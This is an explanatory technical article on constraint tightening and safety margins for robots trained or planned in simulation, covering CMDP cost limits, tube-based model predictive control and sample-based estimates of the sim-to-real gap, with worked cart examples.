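# Constraint tightening and safety margins for robots trained or planned in simulation

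## Why can a robot that is safe in simulation break its limits on hardware, and what does a margin do about it?

In constraint tightening, a technique from robot control and robot learning, engineers hold a controller to a stricter limit in simulation than the physical robot must meet. The difference between the two limits, called the safety margin, allows for the simulator's errors. Process engineers use the same technique for chemical reactors and call the margin a back-off.

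Constraint tightening is used because so much robot training happens in simulation. Simulation is preferred because a learner can try unsafe behaviour without hurting anything, and because simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect (Tangri and Calliess, 2026, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*). But a controller that respects its limits throughout training can still break them as soon as it runs on hardware, where a failure can injure people or damage equipment.

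### The basic terms

A policy is a function, a = π(s), that takes the robot's state s (position, speed, joint angles and so on) and returns its next command, or action, a. In reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that scores how well the task is going.

A simulator predicts a robot's next state from its current state s and a command a, written ŝ′ = f̂(s, a). The physical robot follows its own dynamics f, which nobody knows exactly. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the real and predicted next states, e(s, a) = f(s, a) − f̂(s, a). *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys its causes. Friction and mass are hard to measure, and wear changes a robot's properties. Simulators usually treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid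 and model contact with simplified formulas. Few simulate the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor can deliver less torque than the simulated one when the robot accelerates hardest.

The safe set is the set of states in which every safety limit holds, S = {s : g(s) ≤ 0}. The function g measures how far a state lies beyond the limit, and is negative when there is room to spare. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) required a walking Unitree G1 humanoid to keep its base height at or above 0.67 m, tilt no more than 0.35 rad sideways and 0.5 rad forward or backward, and keep its centre of pressure inside the area that its feet span.

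Reinforcement learning often expresses safety through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead. Every step then carries a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 if it does not. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T].

J(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total cost, d is the cost limit, and E is the average over many runs, or episodes. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a common setting in simulated benchmarks, the robot may be in violation for an average of 25 steps per episode. A developer who has only a simulator can measure only the simulated cost, Ĉ(π), so there are two limits to choose, one for the real system and one for the simulator. Tangri and Calliess write these limits separately and note that they need not be equal.

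### Why the best policy sits at the limit

For example, a cart might have to stop before a wall at 1.00 m and earn more reward the closer it gets. A planner working in whole centimetres stops it at 0.99 m, which is safe in simulation. But the real brakes may grip slightly more or less than the simulated ones, shifting the stopping point by up to 0.03 m in either direction, to anywhere between 0.96 m and 1.02 m. If every error in that range is equally likely, the cart hits the wall in about one run in three. A plan to stop at 0.90 m would be safe under the same error, so collisions happen only when the model is wrong and the plan leaves too little room for the error.

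Good optimisers produce plans that sit right at the limit. For CMDPs, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every optimal policy satisfies C(π) = d exactly whenever the limit is active, meaning that some policy above the limit would earn more reward than any policy within it. If a policy left part of its cost limit unused, running the higher-reward policy in a small fraction of episodes would raise the average reward and still keep the average cost under the limit, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

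A limit that does not bind creates no such pressure. In a controller-selection problem from *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), the constraint is on overshoot, and the policy that ignores it overshoots by about 2.0 cm on average. A limit of 1.75 cm therefore binds, while a limit of 3 cm would change nothing.

Research outside robotics has long shown that tiny errors in the data can make an optimal solution violate its constraints. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) took 90 linear programs from a standard test library, solved each to optimality, and then randomly perturbed the coefficients that looked imprecise by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90, the optimal solution violated some constraint by more than half of that constraint's right-hand side. In one program with 1,000 variables, the worst perturbation of that size produced a violation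 of 450%. Linear programs are not robots, and the other 77 problems did not fail this badly, but the mechanism is the same as in the cart example. An optimal solution sits right at the limit of some constraints, which leaves no room for error in the data.

The one-in-three figure for the cart looks optimistic because it assumed that errors in both directions were equally common. Training keeps the policies that score well in the simulator, and a policy can score well because the simulator is wrong in its favour. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can reach excellent simulated performance simply by exploiting modelling inaccuracies. For example, if the simulated brakes are too strong on one kind of floor, braking late on that floor will score well. The search therefore drifts toward behaviour that works better in simulation than on hardware.

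### Three ways to tighten

The remedy for the cart is to plan as if the wall stood at 0.97 m. The worst error then brings it to 1.00 m, level with the wall (an engineer who wants clear air adds another few millimetres). This is the most literal form of tightening: shrink the set of allowed states, at every step. The planner replaces g(s) ≤ 0 with

g(s) + m ≤ 0,

where m is the safety margin. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee for a simplified model of a car: if m is at least as large as the effect of the model error on g, the true state satisfies the true limit. The margin there is not a constant. It grows with the square of the car's speed and with the curvature of its path, since the simplified model errs most in fast, tight turns. Margins of this kind are also common in model predictive control (MPC), which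 repeatedly plans a short trajectory with a model, applies the first part and plans again; one branch of it, tube-based MPC, derives them from a tube around the planned trajectory.

In a CMDP, the developer can instead tighten the cost limit d by a margin m, training against Ĉ(π) ≤ d − m. If the real expected cost exceeds the simulated one by no more than m, it stays within d. A margin can also cover errors unrelated to physics. Mestres and colleagues derive one for the error that arises when a training algorithm estimates its cost from a finite number of simulated runs and with biased estimators.

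Lowering the cost limit helps only if the simulated cost already responds to near misses, either because the simulator contains some randomness or because the cost rises gradually as the robot approaches its safety limit. Suppose that, for the cart, a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the simulator is deterministic. The plan that stops at 0.99 m then has a simulated cost of exactly zero, so it satisfies a cost limit of 0.0001 as well as one of 0.05, and tightening the limit does not move the cart back from the wall.

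The last form leaves the limit alone and adds a charge to the cost wherever the model is uncertain:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ u(s, a).

Here u measures the uncertainty about the next state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on it. The SPiDR method, for example, uses the disagreement between several simulators as u. If U(π) is the total uncertainty a policy encounters, the constraint becomes Ĉ(π) + λU(π) ≤ d, which is the same as Ĉ(π) ≤ d − λU(π). The penalty therefore lowers the cost limit by a margin that depends on the policy. This margin takes up little of the limit for a cart that brakes gently on a floor where the simulators agree, and much of it for a cart that brakes late on a dusty floor. It also fixes the weakness just described, provided that u is large when the cart brakes late.

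### An average, or every single step

These forms give different guarantees. Shrinking the set of allowed states guarantees that the limit holds at every step, as long as the error bound is right. Lowering the cost limit and penalizing uncertainty both act on an expected total, so their guarantees hold only on average over episodes.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. Even tightening the limit to 10 would not exclude this policy.

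They also measured how common the pattern is, using five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 test episodes per trained policy. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average, so they are weaker evidence. The ninth is the clearest example, with a mean cost of 19 against the limit of 25 but an average of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. The tests involved no change of simulator and no hardware, so the effect of any sim-to-real gap would be additional.

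A limit at every step rules out such bookkeeping. As *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out, low cost at one step then cannot offset an excess at another. Between the two kinds of promise lies a probabilistic one, which asks the robot to stay in the safe set for a whole episode with high probability:

P(sₜ ∈ S for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

A strict enough limit on an average can also bound the probability of leaving the safe set during an episode. If the expected number of steps outside the set is at most δ, so is that probability, because the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this result and stress that the converse does not hold. Episodes for their humanoid last 10 seconds at 50 commands a second, or 500 steps. If a policy fell once in a hundred episodes and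 then lay on the floor for 100 steps, its chance of leaving the safe set would be 1%, within δ = 5%, but its expected number of unsafe steps would be 1, twenty times the allowed 0.05. It would satisfy the probabilistic constraint and fail the average one. The researchers still used the average constraint in their experiments, because learning tended to stall when they imposed the probabilistic one directly.

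### Why randomising the simulator is not a margin

Domain randomization trains one policy across many simulations, each with randomly chosen physical parameters such as friction, mass or delay. Developers hope that the real robot will behave like one more of these simulations.

This makes policies less dependent on any one simulator's quirks, but it does not by itself leave a margin below the limit. The usual constraint applies to the average cost over the simulators, and that average can be 25 when the cost is 10 in half of them and 40 in the other half. If the real robot resembles the second half, a policy that met a limit of 25 in training will incur a cost of 40.

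A robot can break its limit on hardware even when all the simulators agree perfectly. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a robot chooses once between two actions, and either one may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. To illustrate with numbers, leaving out a constant factor, say the first action leads to that state with probability 0.55 in every simulator, the second does so with probability 0.50, and the limit is 0.55. Training picks the first action, which earns more and just meets the limit. In reality the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, so the robot breaks the limit, although every simulator was off by only 0.05. Averaging the simulators would not help, because they all underestimate the probabilities by the same amount. A margin of 0.05 would lower the limit used in training to 0.50, and training would then have to pick the second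 action, which meets the original limit of 0.55 in reality.

As and colleagues saw the same failure on hardware. They trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped only in simulation, then ran each policy on the real machine, five times for the car and ten times for the quadruped. On both machines, policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in the real trials. The trial counts are small, but a failure on two such different machines is hard to attribute to one badly tuned simulator. The result also fits *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), which counts robustness as evidence of safety only when someone ties it to a specific hazard that it reduces.

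### What makes a margin good

A margin is only as reliable as the error estimate used to set it. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) reports a simulation in which the controller planned against a limit of 787 K, 13 K below the true limit of 800 K. The temperature peaked at 799.5 K, so the prediction error used up almost the whole margin. Because the margin was set at the 95th percentile of earlier errors, a larger error remained possible.

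Does a feasible plan remain? Move the cart's imaginary wall back far enough and no braking manoeuvre will stop it in time, at which point the planner has nothing to return. In the controller-selection problem above, even the most cautious choice overshoots by about 0.44 cm on average, so no policy can meet a limit below that. For controllers that check a safety condition r(s, a) ≤ 0 before each action, *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) defines the largest margin that still leaves a permitted action in every state:

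m_max = minₛ maxₐ {−r(s, a)}.

In each state, some action leaves the most slack. A uniform margin can be no larger than the smallest of these best-case slacks, even if every other state has much more room.

A margin makes violations less likely but can also reduce performance, by an amount that varies with the task. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) tightened the limits of learned controllers for two simulated chemical processes. In the first, the probability of breaking a limit fell from 0.82 to 0.01, while the yield fell about 2%, from 0.169 to 0.166. In the second, the probability fell from 0.44 to 0.09, so roughly one run in eleven still broke a limit, and the amount of product fell 22%, from 680 to 532.

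## How does tube-based model predictive control compute a margin?

Tube-based MPC calculates the margin from a disturbance bound, an upper bound on how far the real robot can depart from the model in one step.

Ordinary MPC replans at each step from the robot's measured state, so it corrects for model errors only after they have happened. If a plan runs right up to a wall, an error in a single step can put the robot in a state that already breaks the limit, and then no valid plan exists. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, aimed to fix this with constraint tightening. Replanning offers some protection by itself, but Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, warn that this protection can be arbitrarily small or absent when the state has hard limits.

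### How far the robot can drift from its plan

Control engineers write x for the robot's state, u for its command and x⁺ for the state one step later. A robot with linear dynamics moves according to

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w.

The matrices A and B are the model. The disturbance w is everything the model leaves out: the sim-to-real gap over one step, along with gusts, bumps and so on. Nobody knows w in advance, but the method assumes that it stays inside a known bounded set W. The planner ignores w and works with the nominal system

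z⁺ = Az + Bv,

where z is the predicted state and v the planned command. The sequence of predicted states is the nominal trajectory.

The robot does not execute v alone. Its command is

u = v + K(x − z),

where K is a matrix of feedback gains that the engineer fixes beforehand. The added term pushes the robot back toward the plan. Write e = x − z for the error between the two. Subtracting the nominal system from the real one gives

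e⁺ = Ax + Bv + BKe + w − Az − Bv = (A + BK)e + w.

The planned command v cancels out, so the error evolves the same way whichever plan the robot follows, and an engineer can bound the error once, before the robot moves.

For example, let a cart move by the commanded distance at each step, so that x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.02 m and a feedback gain of −0.5. The error then follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Each step halves the old error and adds at most 0.02 m of new error. Starting from zero, the error can never exceed

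0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + … = 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04 m.

Without feedback, nothing shrinks the old error, and the bound grows by 0.02 m per step. After 20 steps it is 0.40 m, ten times as large as with feedback, and the planner would have to treat a wall at 1.00 m as if it were at 0.60 m. Raković's (2016) lecture *Robust Model Predictive Control*, which uses the same one-line system, compares planning without feedback to "a careless man crossing street". A planner could instead work out a separate response to every possible sequence of disturbances, but Raković calls this intractable. Even if only the two extreme values of w mattered, 20 steps would produce more than a million sequences. Tube-based MPC compromises by fixing the feedback rule and optimising only v.

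### Subtracting the error from the limits

With several state variables, the interval from −0.04 to 0.04 m becomes a set R of possible errors. R has to be invariant: if e lies in R, then (A + BK)e + w must also lie in R, for every w in W. The smallest such set is the infinite sum

W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …,

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The terms die out if the feedback is stabilising, as the halving did for the cart. Software usually has to settle for a slightly larger set, because the sum has no end. In *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019) propose a cheap way to compute one.

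The tube consists of a copy of R around each nominal state. In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) prove that if the real state lies in the copy around z, then at the next step it lies in the copy around z⁺, for any planned command and any allowed disturbance. This property, which makes the tube useful, generalises a 2001 result by Mayne and Langson.

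The true limits say that x must lie in a set X and u in a set U. To keep the whole tube inside them, the planner uses the tightened limits

z ∈ X ⊖ R and v ∈ U ⊖ KR.

The symbol ⊖ stands for a subtraction of sets: X ⊖ R contains the points that stay in X whatever error from R one adds to them. For a flat limit such as hᵀx ≤ b, the subtraction reduces to a single number,

hᵀz ≤ b − m, with m = max hᵀe over all e in R.

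This m is the safety margin. Lorenzetti and Pavone obtain it by solving one small linear program per limit, all before the robot starts.

For the cart, the planner treats the wall at 1.00 m as if it were at 0.96 m. The feedback correction can be as large as 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 m, so the planner's input limit drops from 0.20 m to 0.18 m per step. The guarantee depends on this input margin. If the planner used the full 0.20 m, the motors would have no capacity left for the correction, and the error could grow beyond 0.04 m.

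The size of the tube depends on the gain. The cart's error bound would be 0.10 m with a gain of −0.2 and 0.02 m with a gain of −1, while the input margin is 0.02 m for gains of −0.2, −0.5 and −1. A gain of −1 is the best choice if corrections arrive on time. If they arrive one step late, as they may on a real cart, a gain of −1 no longer damps the error at all, but −0.5 still does.

Raković and Mayne choose the feedback with a linear program that minimises a weighted sum of the shares of the state and input limits that the tube uses up. They test it on a simulated double integrator, a mass with a position and a velocity. A disturbance can shift both by up to 0.5 at every step. The upper limits are 1.85 on position, 2 on velocity and 2.4 on the input. With the feedback from the program, the tightened limits are about 0.93 on position, 1.0 on velocity and 1.5 on the input. Even this optimised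 tube uses up about half of each state limit, because a single disturbance can be about a quarter of the limit.

### A margin that grows along the horizon

A margin of 0.04 m covers the worst error that can ever build up. If each plan starts from the cart's measured position, though, the error at the start of the plan is zero and takes several steps to approach 0.04 m. The planner can therefore use a smaller margin for the near future than for the distant future. After k steps the cart's error is at most

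s_k = 0.02 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ)/(1 − 0.5),

which gives 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 m and so on.

| Step of the plan | Bound without feedback | Growing margin | Planner's wall | Planner's input limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 1.00 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.98 m | 0.19 m |
| 2 | 0.04 m | 0.03 m | 0.97 m | 0.185 m |
| 3 | 0.06 m | 0.035 m | 0.965 m | 0.1825 m |
| 20 | 0.40 m | just under 0.04 m | 0.96 m | 0.18 m |

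The growing margin comes from Chisci and colleagues. The fixed margin is the defining feature of a method that Mayne and Langson outlined in 2001 and that Mayne, Seron and Raković completed in 2005, in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. The 2005 paper also introduced the idea of letting the optimiser choose where the nominal trajectory starts. Suppose a disturbance has left the cart at 0.99 m. A plan that had to start there would immediately break the tightened limit of 0.96 m. But the real cart only needs to be within 0.04 m of the nominal one, so the optimiser can start the nominal trajectory anywhere from 0.95 to 0.96 m and let the feedback bring the real cart back towards it.

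Zanon and Gros (2021), in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, prove that any plan that satisfies the fixed tightening corresponds to a plan that satisfies the growing one, while the reverse can fail. In most situations the two controllers issue the same command, but they differ near the limits. Zanon and Gros simulated an unstable system with two state variables, an input limit of 1 and a plan of four steps. The fixed input margin was about 0.34, whereas the growing margin was 0 at the first step and then 0.18, 0.25 and 0.29. From one starting state, the controller with growing margins immediately applied the full input of −1, which the fixed version could not do. The growing version also found plans from a larger set of starting states.

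Growing margins need no invariant set for the limits along the plan, only a finite sum for each step. For a small two-wheeled balancing robot, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, used the recursion

δ_{i+1} = 0.815 δ_i + δ₁

over a plan of 20 steps of 0.01 s, where δ₁ bounds the error after the first step. By the last step the tube is 5.3 times as wide as after the first, and within 2% of the widest it could ever get. They tested this controller only in simulation; their two hardware runs used a simpler controller with no tightening.

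### Why the planner never runs out of plans

The robot replans at every step, so the margin must keep the current plan safe and also ensure that a valid plan exists each time the robot replans. Recursive feasibility means that if the planner finds a plan now, it will find one at every later step. The proof of this property constructs one valid next plan from the old one, though the planner may pick a better one.

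Suppose the old plan takes the cart to 0.98 m, 0.97 m and then 0.965 m, exactly at the limits set by the growing margins. The worst disturbance pushes the cart to 1.00 m at the first step, level with the wall. The new plan must stay within 0.98 m at its first step and 0.97 m at its second. It can reuse the rest of the old plan, with feedback halving the 0.02 m error at each step. The positions are then 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98 m and 0.965 + 0.005 = 0.97 m, exactly at the new limits.

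The fit is exact because of how the margins grow. The margin at step k + 1 exceeds the margin at step k by precisely what is left of one worst-case disturbance after k steps of feedback:

s_{k+1} = s_k + 0.5ᵏ × 0.02.

When the plan moves forward by one step, every limit relaxes by the amount the latest disturbance could have used up. A planner with arbitrary margins, say 0.02 m at every step, could not rely on this relaxation.

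Fixed margins shorten the argument because, after any allowed disturbance, the real state still lies in the tube around the old plan's next state, so the rest of the old plan remains valid. Lorenzetti and Pavone simplify this further by never restarting the nominal trajectory from a measurement. It continues from its own previous state, so the planner solves an ordinary MPC problem without disturbances, and the standard proof applies unchanged. The drawback is that the plan cannot take advantage of helpful disturbances.

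Both arguments leave the reconstructed plan one step short, because the old plan had N steps and the robot has already used one. To fix this, every plan is required to end in a terminal set of nominal states. From any state in this set, a simple control law chosen in advance keeps the nominal system in the set forever without breaking the tightened state or input limits. The proof adds one step of that law to the end of the old plan, so the new plan has N steps again.

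For the cart with fixed margins, the terminal set is almost trivial because a cart without momentum can stop anywhere. The set includes every position up to 0.96 m, and the control law is to stay put. A vehicle with momentum needs room to brake. If it drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. If its planner looks only 0.3 s ahead, a plan at full speed covers 0.6 m and can look valid when the vehicle is 0.7 m from the wall, even though a collision is already unavoidable. Requiring every plan to end at a standstill in front of the tightened wall prevents this, because the planner must find room to brake before the vehicle moves on.

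When the margins grow over the plan, the terminal set must also allow for what remains of the latest disturbance at the end of the plan. For the cart with a 20-step plan, the remainder is 0.02/2²⁰ m, or about 20 nanometres. It is much larger if the plan is short or the feedback is weak.

The guarantee still holds only if a first plan exists, which wide margins can prevent, and if w stays in W. In practice, engineers often add a fallback. Fici and colleagues let their planner exceed the tightened limits at a steep penalty, so that the optimiser can always return a plan. Their tube-based controller recovered the robot's balance in 58.48% of 5,000 simulated starts, the same share as each of two controllers without tightening. The softened limits may partly explain the identical results. However, the proof of safety no longer applies when the planner exceeds a tightened limit.

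### One number instead of a set

Few robots have linear dynamics. When x⁺ = f(x, u) + w and f is nonlinear, subtracting the nominal system no longer removes the planned state and input from the error equation, so the error evolves differently in different parts of the state space. A steeply tilted quadrotor, for instance, responds to its rotors differently from a hovering one. An invariant set R for such a system is hard to compute and might be wider than necessary for most of the flight.

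Köhler and colleagues replace the set with a single number. They assume that the robot has an incremental Lyapunov function V(x, z), which acts as a squared distance between the real and the nominal state. (An ordinary Lyapunov function measures how far one state is from a fixed resting point. The word "incremental" signals that this one compares two moving trajectories.) It must satisfy two conditions:

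c₁‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c₂‖x − z‖², and V(x⁺, z⁺) ≤ ρ² V(x, z) when w = 0.

The first condition relates V to ordinary distance. The second requires that, under some feedback law, √V falls to at most ρ times its previous value at every step without a disturbance, where ρ < 1. For the cart, V = (x − z)² and ρ = 0.5.

Let s be an upper bound on √V, the tube size, and let w̄ be the most that one disturbance can add to √V. Then

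s_{k+1} = ρ s_k + w̄, with s₀ = 0, so that s_k = w̄ (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

This is the cart's growing margin again, except that s now measures the error of a whole nonlinear robot. Every limit g_j(x, u) ≤ 0 becomes

g_j(z, v) + c_j s_k ≤ 0,

where c_j is the most that g_j can change per unit of s. The constant covers the change in the feedback command as well as the change in state, so motor limits need no separate treatment. Köhler and colleagues prove that the planner is recursively feasible under this tightening and that the real robot satisfies its original limits, given a suitable terminal set. The contraction only has to hold close to the nominal trajectory, as long as s stays small enough for the robot to remain in that neighbourhood.

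The gain over older nonlinear methods can be large. Some of these use no feedback and use a Lipschitz constant L to bound the error, where L is the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. This means setting ρ = L, and if L is above 1, the tube grows exponentially. With L = 1.1 and disturbances of 0.02 m, the bound after 20 steps would be 1.15 m.

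A scalar tube also takes little computation. The optimiser never evaluates V or its feedback law, and needs only constants such as ρ, w̄ and c_j. If w̄ is constant, an engineer can calculate every s_k in advance, and the planning problem is no larger than in ordinary MPC. If w̄ varies with the state, s becomes one more state variable and w̄ one more input. Another approach optimises the shape of an ellipsoidal tube and its feedback gains during operation, which adds n(n + 1)/2 state variables and nm inputs for a robot with n states and m inputs. A quadrotor with 12 states and four rotors would need 78 additional state variables and 48 additional inputs, compared with at most one of each for the scalar tube.

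The drawback is a looser bound, because a single number can scale the tube but not change its shape. For example, a mobile robot's feedback might halve its sideways error at each step but reduce its forward error by only a tenth, with disturbances of up to 0.02 m in both directions. The full error set extends 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04 m sideways and 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.20 m forward. A scalar tube has to use the slower rate, ρ = 0.9, for both directions, so it also requires 0.20 m of clearance on the sides, five times what the robot needs. Rescaling the axes does not help, because the slow rate applies in any units. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge this looseness and describe their tightening as an overapproximation of the one by Chisci and colleagues.

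### Continuous time, and a state the robot can only estimate

The physical robot moves between planning steps, so some designs describe the tube in continuous time:

ds/dt = −ρs + w̄.

Here ρ is a rate per second and no longer a factor per step, and w̄ is a bound at each instant. Starting from zero, the solution is

s(t) = (w̄/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρt)).

The tube widens until the feedback removes error as fast as disturbances add it, which happens at s = w̄/ρ. This steady value corresponds to the cart's 0.04 m. It doubles if the disturbance bound doubles, and halves if the feedback corrects errors at twice the rate.

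All of this has assumed that the controller knows the robot's exact state. A real robot estimates its state from noisy sensors, and the planner then needs a further margin for the estimation error. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, by Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025), adds a constant ε for this purpose, an upper bound on the distance between the true and the estimated state in the same units as s. A limit on obstacle clearance becomes

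g(z) + c(s + ε) ≤ 0.

Motor limits don't need ε because the feedback law computes its command from the estimated state, and the tube around that state already covers every command the motors will receive. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) develops such a controller in stages, starting with plain trajectory tracking, then adding disturbances and finally measurement noise, with proofs at each stage.

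Benders and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor flying in a physics simulator, with a simpler model for the planner. The test therefore involved two simulated systems and no hardware. From logged flights they obtained ρ = 12.5 per second, w̄ = 0.0337 and ε = 0.00345. The steady tube size is 0.0337/12.5 ≈ 0.0027, and the tube reaches 95% of it within a quarter of a second. Adding ε gives a total of about 0.0061 in units of √V, which the constant c converts to metres. More than half of this total comes from estimation error, although the simulated position sensor was accurate to 0.05 mm. The quadrotor flew past an obstacle without leaving its tube.

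Treating the two errors separately can make the margin larger than necessary. Suppose the cart's position sensor errs by up to 0.01 m. Both errors pass through the same feedback loop, so the true error follows e⁺ = 0.5e − 0.5n + w, where n is the sensor error. Its bound is (0.005 + 0.02)/0.5 = 0.05 m, which moves the planner's wall from 0.96 to 0.95 m. A designer might instead bound the distance between the estimate and the plan, then add the sensor error. At each step, the estimate can move up to 0.04 m beyond what the model predicts, with 0.02 m from the disturbance, 0.01 m from the old sensor error and 0.01 m from the new one. The resulting bound is 0.04/0.5 + 0.01 = 0.09 m. Both bounds are valid, but the second is nearly twice as large because it is calculated as if each appearance of the same sensor error were independent. Lorenzetti and Pavone avoid this in the linear case by computing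 one invariant set for both errors together.

A constant ε must also be large enough for the worst moment of the run. In *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds*, Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2021) replace it with a usually smaller bound that the robot updates from its recent measurements.

Even a constant ε is harder to obtain on hardware than in simulation. Benders and colleagues calibrated theirs by comparing the estimated state with the true one, which only a simulator can supply, and they advise using a more conservative calculated value on a real robot. They also note that Singh and colleagues' earlier demonstration of a tube-based planner on a real quadrotor relied on additional safety margins of more than half a metre, which the experimenters chose by rule of thumb.

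## How is the model error measured and turned into a margin?

Tube-based MPC takes the disturbance bound as given. If an engineer assumes that the cart's model errs by at most 0.02 m per step but the real errors reach 0.03 m, the cart can drift 0.06 m from its plan, although the planner has allowed for only 0.04 m. The bound must therefore come from measurements. But any finite set of measurements may miss the worst error, so every method must also account for errors that nobody has measured.

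### The largest error in a random sample

The simplest procedure is to run the robot, compare each measured next state with the model's prediction, and keep the largest difference. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, work out how many comparisons this takes. They draw N pairs of a state and a command at random, try each pair on the hardware and record the prediction error rᵢ = ‖f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − f̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)‖. The estimated gap is

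Λ = max(r₁, …, r_N).

This Λ covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the errors that the same sampling procedure could produce, with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The proof is short. Let q be the level that a fraction ε of errors exceed. The largest of N errors stays below q only if every one of them does, and for independent samples this happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. (Akella and colleagues get the result from scenario optimisation, a theory of problems with too many constraints to check, in which the solver enforces only a random sample of them.)

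Coverage and confidence are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of future errors that lie below Λ. Confidence is the chance that the coverage claim is true at all, since an unlucky engineer may happen to draw N small errors. The formula gives these sample counts:

| Coverage | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 97% | 99 | 152 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
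| 99.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence the sample count is close to 3/ε, so halving the uncovered share ε doubles the hardware time. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than raising the coverage. The formula needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but the samples must be independent, and the robot must later meet states and commands like those in the sample. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the errors that remain uncovered.

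Akella and colleagues tried the procedure on a quadruped and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modeled both as a unicycle, a point that moves forward at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate. The quadruped's walking controller converts these commands into leg movements a thousand times a second. The model leaves out the legs, so the measured gap has to account for their effect on the robot's motion.

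To get roughly independent samples, the researchers sent the robot to a random position, recorded its state once it came within 0.1 m of that position, and applied a random command. They compared prediction and measurement after 0.033 s for the wheeled robots and 0.1 s for the quadruped. They kept the command running for a second or more so that the next sample would start from an unrelated position.

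On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, which by the formula covers 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. The researchers collected 2,400 samples in all, and 0.198 was above the 99.5% level of the full set, although that set included the 600 samples used to calculate the gap. For the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough for 97% coverage, and did not check the result against a larger set.

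The figure of 0.198 is hard to interpret because the norm mixes metres and radians. A Robotarium robot can travel at most 0.0066 m in 0.033 s, so an error of 0.198 presumably comes almost entirely from the heading or from the measurement. A disturbance set of this radius still allows the position to jump by almost 20 cm in a single step. Separate bounds for position and heading would avoid this, but the formula above holds only for a single bound. Two bounds would need the more general theorem that Akella and colleagues start from, which requires about 950 samples instead of 600.

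The researchers used the gap to test controllers, not to tighten a planner's limits. After each step of the unicycle model, their simulator added a random disturbance drawn uniformly from all disturbances of size up to Λ. They tried at least ten controllers per robot in randomly generated obstacle courses and kept one that, by the same counting argument, succeeds in at least 99% of such simulated runs, with 95% confidence. 300 collision-free runs are enough to establish this.

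The chosen controllers then ran on hardware without further tuning. The Robotarium trials had ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the quadruped trials had five fixed obstacles. All 40 Robotarium runs and all ten quadruped runs succeeded. Hardware results are scarce in this literature, but so few runs are weak evidence by themselves. At 95% confidence, the counting formula gives a success rate of at least 93% for 40 runs without a failure, and at least 74% for ten.

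The 99% from simulation does not carry over to the hardware either. The theorem ensures that most real errors fit inside the disturbance set, but the simulator draws from that set at random, and random errors tend to cancel. A real error may point the same way at every step, for instance because a wheel is slightly smaller than its specification. For the cart without feedback, 20 errors of 0.02 m in the same direction add up to 0.40 m. If each error is a random number between −0.02 and 0.02 m, the total is typically about 0.05 m. A tube built from the same bound would cover both cases, because it is sized for errors that point in the worst direction at every step.

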